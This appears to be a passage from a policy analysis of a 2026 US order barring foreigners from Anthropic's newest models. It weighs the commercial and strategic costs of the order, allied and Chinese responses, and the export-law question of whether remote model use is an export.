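In the example, earnings fall by 80 percent when a rival catches up, but customers may stay because they trust their supplier or because switching takes work. If foreign sales were allowed and earnings fell only to $0.5 billion a month, the company would recover its $10 billion in 20 months even with no lead time. Free-riding would then cost the company money without threatening its next model.

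Anthropic's closest rival may be another American company. If OpenAI matches Anthropic's new model after five months, a ban that delays Moonshot by a year does little to extend Anthropic's lead.

### Foreign customers' share of the bill

The 40 percent in the example is invented, but foreign sales do make up a large part of Anthropic's revenue. About a third of its 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese news item on the company's filing. That was about $1.5 billion. If the share was the same in the third quarter of 2026, foreign customers paid Anthropic about $5.7 billion in those three months, more than it spent on short-term computing.

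The main economic argument against barring all foreigners from frontier models is that foreign customers help fund the research. A bank in Toronto that pays for Claude, for example, helps cover the cost of research done in San Francisco. If the bank loses access, Anthropic must find the money elsewhere or do less research.

Anthropic might not lose the full amount, because serving foreign customers also uses expensive chips. The company has at times wanted more computing power than cloud providers would supply, so it could sell some of the freed capacity to Americans. That would become harder as the data centres it has ordered come into use. Anthropic would still have to pay for them, and Americans might not want all the capacity that foreigners had stopped using.

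Barring only adversaries would cost developers much less than barring all foreign users. Anthropic already forbids use from within China, and Just Security notes that American developers have little direct commercial access to the Chinese market. A government could therefore bar users in China without costing developers many lawful sales, and customers in Canada or Japan could keep paying. The companies that American officials accuse of copying are all Chinese, so a narrow rule would also target the right users if developers could recognise them.

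The cost would rise if the government defined adversaries broadly. Anthropic warns in its filing that new rules could stop it from serving customers with links to China, and that it might have to add technical controls and limit where it offers its models (Zhou 2026, *The China Clause*). A rule against users inside China would affect few of its paying customers, but excluding every firm with a Chinese shareholder could shut out many businesses in Singapore or Europe.

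Another approach is to penalize copying and leave ordinary foreign sales alone. Just Security argues that copiers currently expect to gain a lot and lose almost nothing, and proposes trade restrictions on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, followed by sanctions if they continue. Fedasiuk would also use sanctions, but only against large-scale fraud. He argues that trying to stop distillation altogether would protect two or three large developers and hurt all the others.

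Sanctions can cause losses outside the AI industry. Just Security warns that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals. The United States has almost no capacity to separate heavy rare earths, which manufacturers use in the magnets of electric cars and guided missiles.

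## The argument for selling access worldwide

Foreign customers help pay for American research, and people who favour wide access argue that selling to them also makes the United States safer. Suppose a hospital group in Jakarta builds its records system on Claude. Its programmers learn Anthropic's tools, its managers get used to American contract terms, and Alibaba has one fewer customer for Qwen. If thousands of organisations do the same, Chinese developers have a smaller market, and the US government gains influence over countries that would suffer if they lost the service.

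Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, makes this case for AEI, a free-market think tank. He argues that American operating systems, cloud services and internet companies became global standards because people everywhere wanted to use them, and that the United States gained profits, influence and talented immigrants as a result. He expects countries that build their economies on American AI to adopt American technical standards and keep buying American products. If Washington blocks legitimate foreign customers, he argues, they will buy AI from other suppliers. He warns that new suppliers tend to outlast the restrictions that created them.

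### From use to dependence

Companies stayed with Microsoft's Windows partly because the programs they had bought for it would not run on anything else. Users can switch more easily from an AI model served through an API. A programmer already has the full transcript of her exchanges with the model, so she can send the same request to another developer's model after fairly small changes to her code. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, makes switching even easier.

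Switching is harder once a customer has built a lot on one model. A company that uses Claude for long tasks has to check that a new model follows its instructions and can use its software tools, and its security staff have to approve the new supplier. The company also loses the encrypted reasoning from unfinished tasks. But this is probably only weeks of work for most companies, and many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract.

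Software and expertise also accumulate around a popular system, Jamison points out. A programmer who has spent a year with Claude Code will probably ask for it in her next job, so firms that want to hire people like her have a reason to offer it.

Jamison also argues that developers with more users get more data and feedback for improving their models. Hosted models have an advantage over open-weight ones in this respect. Anthropic can see which of the Jakarta hospital group's requests fail, while Alibaba would learn nothing from a copy of Qwen running on the group's own machines. Jamison gives no figures for how much foreign use adds to what developers already learn from Americans. It probably adds most where foreign requests differ from American ones, for example in language.

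Dependence also gives Washington leverage. In May 2025, the Carnegie Endowment recommended using chips to "cut smart deals" with geopolitical swing states, countries that could side with either Washington or Beijing. Model access gives more immediate leverage because a provider can cut off a hosted model within hours, while a country keeps the chips it has already bought.

### The AI Action Plan and the export programme

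The Trump administration adopted much of this view nearly a year before it restricted Fable 5. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 aimed to "drive adoption of American AI systems, computing hardware, and standards throughout the world" (Kerry, *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, Brookings Institution, 2026). Under the plan, the Commerce and State Departments were to work with industry on "full-stack" export packages for allies, according to MeriTalk.

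A full-stack package contains everything a customer needs to use AI, including chips, data storage, models, security and applications. Consortia of companies assemble the packages, and the US government promotes them abroad. The programme excludes Chinese companies and technologies, according to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026). William Kimmitt, who runs the programme, hopes the world's next AI infrastructure will be "built on American technology, standards, and values", as quoted by the Commerce Department's International Trade Administration. A full-stack package is also harder to leave than an API, because a ministry that buys its chips, security and applications together has much more to replace.

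The Commerce Department accepted applications from companies from 1 April to 30 June 2026 and received 78, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). For the last 18 days of that period, the department was also barring every foreigner from Anthropic's two newest models.

On 16 November, the department named the first 33 consortia. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, with SI standing for "Super Intelligence". *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes a "menu" that American commercial diplomats will offer to foreign governments and companies. If a buyer chooses a package, US officials help the sellers deal with the buyer's government, and the sellers get faster export control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. The business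 software company Salesforce, for example, offers AI agents that run on its own and other companies' models. A second phase opened for applications on 30 November and lets companies seek support for single deals without offering the full stack.

It is too early to say whether the programme has won American companies any customers they would not have won anyway. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned in June that it could become a way of approving deals the industry would pursue without it. Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. In December 2025, CNAS (2025) recommended concentrating on "swing markets", where companies may invest less than American strategic interests justify. The benefits Stan lists do not include a promise that the service will continue, which may be what a foreign ministry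 most wants after June.

Some of the largest deals are for hardware. In November, the Commerce Department agreed to allow exports of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips to Qatar, according to the department's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Chip sales alone do not make a country dependent on American models, because the same chips can run open-weight Chinese ones. Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Qwen, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser's *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026). Supporters of the full-stack programme can cite such cases as a reason to sell chips and models together.

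### The Snowden leaks and the chip controls

Kerry was acting secretary of commerce in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about the NSA's surveillance of foreigners' email. President Obama reassured Americans that the programme did not apply to US citizens. Kerry recalls that this alarmed everyone else, and that Europeans began looking for local data centres and service providers. He thinks the June order did similar damage, because it also distinguished Americans from foreigners and so treated allies as adversaries.

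The distrust after Snowden lasted, and the European Union's highest court has since struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States. But although customers were angry in 2013, most stayed with American companies. Kerry gives no figure for the business those companies lost, and thirteen years later European politicians were still complaining about their dependence on American technology.

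Customers may leave faster than they did after the Snowden affair in 2013. American companies kept serving Europeans then, whereas Fable's users lost access to the product. Leaving an American cloud provider in 2013 also meant finding another provider with data centres and moving files there, while a company that wants to leave Claude can download an open-weight model and run it on hardware it already owns or rents.

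Graylin and Rosenwasser draw a lesson from the export controls on chips. They argue that three years of tightening these controls failed to hold China back and may have helped it catch up, by forcing Chinese companies to build cheap, self-sufficient technology and give it away. James Lewis similarly argues in an article for CEPA that misapplied export controls spur foreign competition, and that American officials overestimate how unique their country's technology is.

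The chip controls are a weak precedent for banning foreign use of a model. Nobody knows how far Chinese developers would have got with unlimited American chips, so the narrowing gap does not show that the controls helped them. The controls were also aimed at an adversary, whereas a ban on foreign use would affect customers such as a Canadian bank, which has no national programme to replace American technology. Graylin and Rosenwasser's article reports that when Washington allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing discouraged Chinese developers from buying it, although it was better than the domestic chips available to them. This counts against the hope of making China dependent, because a government determined not to rely on the United States can refuse a good product. Wide access is better at creating dependence among customers who mainly want the best model they can afford.

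Graylin and Rosenwasser add that a ban on foreigners would bar most engineers at American labs from using their own models, since up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading labs were born abroad. This overstates the effect, because some of those engineers have become American citizens. But the June order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and a lasting ban like it would make it harder for American developers to hire from abroad.

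### The trouble with using leverage

A threat to cut off a customer works only if the customer believes it. Before June, most foreign companies had little reason to worry that the US government would cut off their access to a commercial AI model. The order made the threat believable and gave every foreign buyer a reason to prepare for another such order.

Suppose, as an invented example, that Claude is worth $1 million a year more to a bank than the next best model, and that a sudden cutoff would cost the bank $20 million. If the bank thinks the chance of a cutoff is 2 percent a year, its expected loss is $400,000 a year, so it keeps using Claude. If it decides after June that the chance is 10 percent, its expected loss rises to $2 million a year, and it would do better to switch to the next best model.

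The bank could also spend $0.2 million a year to keep a second model tested and ready. If this reduced the cost of a cutoff to $4 million, the yearly cost of the risk would be:

0.10 × $4 million + $0.2 million = $0.6 million

That is less than the $1 million the bank gains from Claude, so the bank remains Anthropic's customer. But the US government has lost most of its leverage, because a cutoff would now cost the bank $4 million instead of $20 million. American developers could therefore keep their foreign sales while the US government's influence over the buyers shrank.

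Washington's June order frightened foreign customers without winning a concession from their governments, because it dealt with a supposed security problem in Fable and was not part of a negotiation.

Shortly afterwards, Commerce Secretary Lutnick proposed at the G7 summit in France that "trusted partners" should get privileged access to the newest models. In another article for CEPA, Marta Granados Hernández argues that this would make access a privilege that Washington could grant or remove at will, and that allies would scramble to get on the list of trusted partners. An ally might well cooperate to get on the list but also build an alternative in case it is later removed.

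Customers who switch to Chinese models may still risk losing access. Jamison cites reports that Beijing is considering tighter export controls on its best models. If it imposes them, a hosted Chinese model will be no safer than an American one. However, neither government can take back weights that a customer has already downloaded.

Washington could reduce foreign customers' fear of losing access by publishing rules on who can be cut off, on what grounds and with how much notice. Kerry describes how the Obama administration tried to repair the damage after Snowden by declassifying documents, appointing an independent board and adding safeguards for foreigners. He recommends similar openness about AI, along with legislation and joint safety reviews with allies. Clear rules would reassure foreign customers partly because they would limit the government's freedom to use access as a bargaining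 tool. The August 2026 review framework does not provide this reassurance because the administration has kept it secret.

### Customers who left after June

Lewis writes that European and Asian customers "now look to other, less erratic sources", but gives no numbers. Kerry, Jamison, and Graylin and Rosenwasser do not count lost customers either. Four days after the order, Fortune (2026) said foreign customers might drift towards homegrown models, but noted that Europe had "no real answer" of its own.

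Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter in late 2024 and roughly 61 percent of the usage among the top models in 2026. But they published this less than three weeks after the order, so the increase almost entirely reflects choices customers made before the order. OpenRouter's users are also unusually free to switch models, and counting tokens gives extra weight to cheap models that people use in bulk.

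There is better evidence that rivals saw an opportunity. The day after the order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 and advertised access without borders. The city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Qwen a day later, and a Japanese developer promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser say all three were responding to American policy. The advertising may have been a response, but Z.ai could not have trained its model in a day. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged customers around the world to use open-weight models so that they could control their own fate. The companies had a commercial interest in making these claims, and none of this shows how many customers accepted their offers.

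Anthropic warned in its prospectus that government actions could reduce its revenue and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies routinely list such risks for investors, so the warning does not show that customers had left. Anthropic's revenue was higher in the third quarter than in the entire first half of the year, so a mass departure of foreign customers seems unlikely, though sales might have grown even faster without the order. Total revenue also would not show whether customers who stayed had arranged a backup.

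A breakdown of Anthropic's sales by country and month would show whether foreign customers had cut their spending relative to American customers. To find out whether the US government had lost leverage, researchers would also need to ask foreign companies how many AI suppliers they use and how quickly they could switch.

### Which foreigners should have access

Supporters of restrictions can accept much of this argument and reply that the government only has to choose which foreigners get access. It can treat a bank in Toronto differently from a Chinese spy. In a 2025 article on chips, the Carnegie Endowment recommended sorting countries into tiers. It called for giving partners such as India, Israel and Poland better terms than the Biden administration had offered, and for tougher measures against smuggling to China. It also partly accepted the market-leadership argument, warning that too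 much control would cut American companies off from major foreign markets.

Most advocates of wide access also accept some limits. Jamison would deny advanced AI to adversaries and restrict abilities with clear military uses. In *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, the America First Policy Institute supports making American AI the global default, but with "rigorous and consistent security rules" to keep chips and cloud computing away from adversaries. Graylin and Rosenwasser come closest to opposing any denial of access, but they accept that a model like Mythos could give a hostile user real advantages if its safeguards failed.

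Official policy in November combined the two aims. On the 15th, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to stop restricted countries from using advanced American chips through data centres elsewhere. In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency also said that the United States was committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology". The Commerce Department named its 33 export consortia the next day.

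The two camps therefore largely agree that American companies should sell to allies and refuse adversaries. The June order instead treated Canadians and Chinese alike. The damage that critics describe is good evidence against banning all foreigners, but much weaker evidence against banning only adversaries.

They disagree more about countries in between, such as the Gulf states. Washington has to be willing to refuse access if it wants to use it as leverage there, but it should sell as much as possible before Chinese developers do if it wants American models to become the standard. A strict government would also ask these countries for more before selling to them, such as proof that Chinese companies cannot use their accounts.

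Access to the newest models is also disputed, even for allies. Jamison wants the world to have the best models American companies can offer. The administration has preferred to start with a few approved partners, as it did with Mythos 5. A wait of a few weeks, like the one for GPT-5.6, would probably not drive many allied customers away, but they would have much more reason to look for other suppliers if they could only ever get older models.

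## How governments outside the United States see it

A ministry in London or Jakarta that uses a model on American servers runs the risk that someone else will switch it off. China, by contrast, has strong models of its own and makes many of them freely available. In 2026, Chinese officials began to consider whether to keep giving them away.

### Access as part of national defence

Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, argued in August 2026 that access to frontier models is becoming part of a country's cyber defence. An export order does little to stop attackers, who can use a false account, a stolen key or an open-weight model. But it does close the ordinary accounts that power companies and hospitals in allied countries hold in their own names. Defenders in those countries could then lose access to frontier models while attackers kept using models that are nearly as good.

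Some evidence suggests that AI helps defenders. In July 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, in time for a patch. Previously, only attackers had known about it. IBM found that organisations with extensive AI and automation in their security work saved more than $2 million per breach on average, though they may also be richer and better run.

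Neither example shows that defenders need the newest model. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that defenders don't need it for routine work, such as sorting through logs or deciding which patches to install first. They also describe the danger as mostly in the future. Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the White House to lift the June order, writing that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". They were arguing that the ban was pointless, but if they were right, a defender who lost Fable could do much of the same work with another model.

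That may not stay true. A defender who tested AISI's Zero Energy network with GPT-5.6 Sol would have concluded it was safe, but GPT-6 Astra could break in.

### Why most states cannot train their own

Woodward and Rogoyski think almost no country can use the obvious remedy of building its own frontier model. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier AI and produce all fifty of the top-ranked models. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips, a normal size for frontier work in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity, compared with about 5 megawatts for Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer.

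It does get cheaper to match an old model. Better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability about every eight months. Suppose that a model cost $50 million to train in 2023. Three years allow four and a half halvings, so a state could match it in 2026 for:

$50 million ÷ 2^4.5 ≈ $2.2 million

Meanwhile, the cost of training a frontier model has grown by about 2.4 times a year since 2016, and faster since 2020. Even at the slower rate, the 2026 equivalent of that model would cost:

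$50 million × 2.4³ ≈ $690 million

Keeping up with frontier models would cost a state about 300 times as much as owning a three-year-old model, not counting researchers and failed experiments. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a determined state can always build an older model, but that its adversaries may be using a better one.

Kerry counts some 46 countries with 135 publicly funded "sovereign AI" projects, which aim to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. About 70 percent of the projects in one index have a foreign partner, usually an American one, so a country that stops relying on American models may still depend on American chips or cloud services. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested $148 billion since early 2024 and has its own open-weight models, Falcon, but it still relies on American chips and accepted limits on its cooperation with China to get them.

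### Which remedies would have helped in June

Most states cannot train a frontier model, so Woodward and Rogoyski argue that they should secure access to foreign ones and prepare in case they lose it. Their first recommendation is to negotiate guarantees with Washington, including published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exemptions for allies.

A general exemption for allies would probably not have kept Fable running in Britain on 12 June. Anthropic could not separate Americans from foreigners in time, and it would have had the same trouble separating British users from Iranian ones. An exemption for named institutions would have been easier to apply. Two weeks later, the Commerce Department used this approach to let approved American organisations back onto Mythos 5. If Britain's cyber agency had been on such a list from the start, Anthropic could probably have left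 its account open. Advance consultation would also have helped, since even a few days' warning would have let customers move their work.

Woodward and Rogoyski also suggest writing notice periods into contracts. These would have helped little in June, because a supplier cannot promise to keep serving a customer after the supplier's government orders it to stop.

The June order was a mild test of reliance on American models. Fable had been out for only three days, so few organisations can have come to depend on it. Businesses had tasks interrupted, but they could resume them with a slightly weaker model, because OpenAI's models and Anthropic's older ones were still on sale. A second American supplier would have helped that same evening, but it would be useless if Washington cut off every American model at once. This is why Woodward and Rogoyski prefer suppliers in different countries.

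Their remaining safeguard is an open-weight model that the government runs at home. They estimate that the necessary computing centre would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars, which many states can afford. Of their remedies, only this one would work in a total cutoff without anyone else's permission. The government would still have a model, though it would be weaker than the best American ones, especially at hacking.

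Governments that download the weights also need hardware to run them. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 linked AI chips, so a ministry that had saved the file but bought no hardware could not have used it. Woodward and Rogoyski also advise governments to store the weights themselves, since a download site can close, and to practise switching over. Their longer-term proposals, such as training more specialists and sharing data centres with neighbours, could have helped in June only if governments had started years earlier.

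The US government has adopted a similar policy for itself. In a memorandum of 5 June, one week before the order to Anthropic, the president told American national security agencies to use models from several suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

Open-weight models also carry a political risk, because most of the best ones are Chinese. In July, after reports that Washington might restrict these models, the Little Tech Association wrote to the administration on behalf of 179 founders and companies, asking it to treat a model that a foreign adversary operates differently from published weights that an American company runs on its own machines. If Washington rejected that distinction and pressed its allies to do the same, those allies could lose their open-weight fallback as well. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, doubts that such pressure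 would work now that other countries know American models "might vanish overnight".

### What allied governments said and did

Some of the criticism in June came from people in office. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology sovereignty, called the cutoff "another wake-up call", Kerry reports. President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

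Other critics spoke only for themselves. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister who is running for president, said a country dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said British hospitals had been piloting Fable, although they could have had access to it for three days at most.

Most of the policies that people cite as responses to the order came before it. The European Commission proposed its Technological Sovereignty Package, which covers chips, AI, cloud services and open-source software, earlier in June. Canada's national AI strategy, which promised Canadians "choices in the AI tools they use", came out the week of the order, according to Bracy, too soon to be a reaction. These governments already wanted to depend less on American technology, and the order gave them a vivid example to use at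 home.

Allies had also complained about access before anyone lost it. Kerry heard foreign diplomats object that Project Glasswing initially admitted only American participants. A guarantee against sudden cutoffs would not have satisfied them, because their countries had never had access to the model.

Washington had offered allies cooperation on AI, but in general terms. Twenty-four governments have joined Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on secure AI supply chains that mentions partnerships on "strategic stacks". In February, Michael Kratsios of the White House offered to help other countries achieve "strategic autonomy". As Kerry describes them, neither includes a promise to keep a particular model available. Lutnick's G7 proposal for trusted partners came closer to such a promise, but allies still worried about losing access.

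### Beijing's talks with its AI companies

On 7 July, Reuters reported that Chinese officials were considering limits on foreign access to China's best models. Knobloch writes in *Beijing considering restricting access to China's leading AI models* that the Ministry of Commerce had led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai over the previous month. Two of Reuters' sources said the talks covered open-weight models as well as closed ones. Officials also discussed making the leak or theft of AI technology a national security crime and restricting who may invest in Chinese AI start-ups.

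All of this comes from three unnamed people who spoke to Reuters. Neither the government nor the companies answered Reuters' questions. Several other outlets summarised the Reuters story, so their reports do not confirm it. One of them, Nusca (2026), *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models*, lists "X.ai" among the participants, evidently a mistake for Z.ai. The sources said that officials had decided nothing, had set no timetable and might apply any limits only to future models, according to The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models*.

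Press accounts also described a three-tier system. Developers would only have to notify the government of simple open-source models, while advanced ones would go through a security review. The most capable would stay unpublished or be available only inside China. Chinese legal experts, not the ministry, had proposed this system at a discussion in May, and an official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary.

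Later evidence on whether China would restrict open-weight models was mixed. On 17 July, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source, and some observers took this as a decision in favour of open weights. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi's next point was the need to "ensure security and controllability". Leaders of Chinese AI labs reported no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

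### The October draft

On 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's export control list. The draft is much milder than the July reports suggested. A Ministry of Commerce spokesperson explained it in a question-and-answer session, reproduced in 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The main test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. By that test, a foreigner who queries a Chinese model through an API or app is not receiving an export, even if the model contains restricted technology.

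The American order of June worked almost the other way round:

| Activity | US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Chinese draft |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign use through an API or app | Licence required | No licence required |
| Installing a covered model on servers abroad | Licence required | Licence required, but automatic in lower-risk cases such as the company's own cloud |
| Publishing weights | Not at issue, since both models are closed | Automatic licence |
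| Technology already public | Not at issue | Outside the controls |

The draft would also ban some exports, including AI that generates and alters malicious code and the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive state data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would restrict exports of AI that helps find software vulnerabilities. The spokesperson did not explain how this applies to a general-purpose model that is very good at hacking, such as Mythos. If such a model counted as banned technology, a Chinese developer could not publish it, however lenient the rules on open source were.

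The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. In the meantime, companies have had to register before exporting any of the listed technologies. On 22 October, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing, according to 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026). The account was trying to reassure people that policy had not changed. Still, the two cases suggest that registration does not stop ordinary releases for now.

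The July reports could still have been accurate despite the draft. Officials may have considered stricter limits and dropped them after hearing from the companies, or they may be planning separate rules for the strongest models.

### Beijing's reasons and Washington's

Both governments worry about hacking. Two of Reuters' sources said that Chinese authorities feared the US government would use Mythos against China. The consultancy Trivium China suggests in *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) that if a Chinese developer published the weights of an equally strong model, Americans without access to their own country's best models could use it to attack China. Others might use it against a third country, which would then blame Beijing. The ministry gives a similar explanation in public, though it refers to criminals and other non-state groups and says the controls target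 no particular country.

Trivium China also thinks that Beijing wants a way to decide who gets a dangerous model, as Washington already has. In July, China had no standard procedure for blocking a model before release. MacCarthy replies that China already reviews AI services for political content before launch and could easily adapt that system. Under the October draft, developers would also need a licence to publish restricted technology, which would give officials another way to block a model. Even if the government granted licences automatically at first, it could later stop doing so.

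The US and Chinese governments also want to keep their technology from each other. The US government complains that Chinese companies copy American models through the API. China's government seems more worried about losing people and companies. In April it blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of the Chinese start-up Manus, and in May it widened its restrictions on foreign travel by AI specialists. China has less to fear from copying as long as its companies publish their models' weights, since anyone can already download them.

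Restrictions would also affect the two countries differently. American developers would mainly lose revenue, while Chinese developers earn little from many of their foreign users but gain in other ways. China cannot buy as many advanced chips as the United States, so it publishes models and lets programmers around the world improve them, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models*. Chinese models also won users abroad through low prices and free downloads, and Trivium China warns that withholding all new models could ruin China's competitiveness. Beijing therefore has a strong reason to exempt ordinary releases, as the draft does.

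Chinese researchers have also long used American models through proxies. MacCarthy writes that the authorities tolerated this until recently, when they told people to remove Anthropic's models because of alleged surveillance. Alibaba has banned its staff from using Claude for the same reason. Like a hospital in London, Beijing fears losing the service, but it also fears what the Americans can see while the service is running.

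### Models already released for download

If Beijing decided to restrict its best models, it could treat a closed model the way Washington treated Fable. Alibaba could stop answering foreign requests within hours and resume if the government lifted the restriction.

Beijing has less control over models whose weights have been published. If a city government in Brazil had downloaded a Qwen model to its own servers, it could keep using the model even if Beijing ordered Alibaba to remove the download page. Another foreign company could also keep hosting the model for customers who have no servers. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Beijing has few of these abroad because the hosting companies and their chips are mostly outside its reach. The October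 draft reflects this limit by excluding technology that is already public.

The government has power mainly over future versions. If Alibaba stopped publishing new models, the city could keep using its old one for years. It would gradually fall further behind, but it would have time to find another supplier.

Chinese officials would also have to find any danger before a model's weights were published, when far fewer people would have tested it. The Commerce Department acted against Fable three days after its release, when Anthropic could still withdraw it. If Z.ai published the weights of an equally capable model, copies could reach thousands of machines within three days, including those of the hackers Beijing was worried about, and officials could not undo the release if they had missed a serious problem.

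## Whether using a model remotely counts as an export

Under China's draft rules, sending a question to a Chinese model from abroad does not count as an export. American law is less clear. In June 2026, a Commerce Department order treated foreign use of Fable 5 as an export, although the department's own export agency, BIS, had told companies for years that foreign use of software on an American server was not one. The department lifted the order before any court ruled on it, so it could make the same claim about another model.

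### The statute, the regulations and the letter

Most American export controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets the executive branch regulate the export of sensitive items, their re-export from one foreign country to another, and their transfer within a foreign country. BIS writes the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. They cover goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use another item. The instructions for making a controlled chip, for example, are technology.

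To ban foreign use of a model under these rules, Commerce has to show both that the regulations cover the model and that letting a foreigner use it is an export.

Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export, known as a deemed export. The rule treats the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, so a release to an engineer who was born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen is an export to Canada. U.S. citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons under the rule.

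BIS usually changes its controls by publishing a rule, but it can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and privately. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has fairly regularly used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before issuing a broader public restriction. The June letter to Anthropic was wider in scope, covering all foreigners worldwide.

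Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in it. One is a section of the act that authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis to the fear about foreign intelligence services. But the regulation applies to particular countries, and the firm knows of no precedent for using it against every foreign person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Commerce did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. The government could defend this ground much more easily in a case about users in Russia than in one about a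 programmer at a bank in Toronto.

### Weights and the AI Diffusion Rule

Model weights fit the export rules most cleanly, as Rozenshtein notes. They are a file, so a company that copies them to a server in Frankfurt has sent them abroad. Giving a foreigner access to them is also probably a release of technology, according to the Harvard essay. But the technology has to be required for some other item that the rules cover, and Mayer Brown points out that Commerce did not name one.

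An export control on model weights would affect Anthropic far more than its customers. Anthropic would need a licence to run the model in a foreign data centre or to give a foreign engineer access to the weights. A programmer in Toronto could keep using the model, at least as long as it ran on a machine in the United States.

The AI Diffusion Rule gave model weights their own entry on the control list, 4E091. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but left the text in place. It formally removed most of the rule, including the entry for weights, in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Rozenshtein is therefore mistaken in writing that Trump rescinded the rule immediately on returning to office.

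The entry was therefore still in the regulations when Commerce wrote to Anthropic, but the department did not rely on it. Doing so would have meant reviving a rule it had publicly criticised for stifling American innovation. Since November, BIS has had no dedicated control on model weights, although export law suits them better than any other part of a model.

### Answers as controlled technology

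Rozenshtein suggests that Commerce could instead treat some of a model's answers as exports. If a model tells a foreign user how to build a controlled cyberattack tool, the answer may be technology, and it is clearly sent to the user. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* also argues that some answers are controlled, depending on the exchange. Answers about weapons may fall under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), a separate and often stricter set of rules.

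This theory covers only a small share of what a model writes. If the programmer in Toronto asks Fable to tidy up a spreadsheet, she receives nothing that export law controls. To justify banning her anyway, Commerce would have to argue that any user might get a dangerous answer and that Anthropic's safeguards could not prevent it. Rozenshtein accepts that a blanket ban needs this preventive justification, so the case would depend on how serious Amazon's jailbreak was.

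The Harvard essay objects that Commerce did not use this theory. Commerce's letter named the two models but no category of answers. BIS has also written that "potential access" to technology is not a release, and an answer the model has not yet generated is only potential. The objection is strong against the June order but would be weaker against an order that barred a developer from giving foreigners, say, working attack code for industrial control systems, because that order would apply to specific information that a user receives.

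### Use of a hosted model

BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 on software that runs in the cloud. According to Mayer Brown, BIS consistently held that remote use is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the agency's website after the June order. An API customer does not see the model itself, and BIS added in a 2016 rule that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release.

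The government's case, as the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless sets it out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, is that export controls have always applied to intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is "exactly the kind of dual-use capability the regime exists to govern". Commerce has also signalled repeatedly over the past five years that it considers advanced AI within its export powers, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

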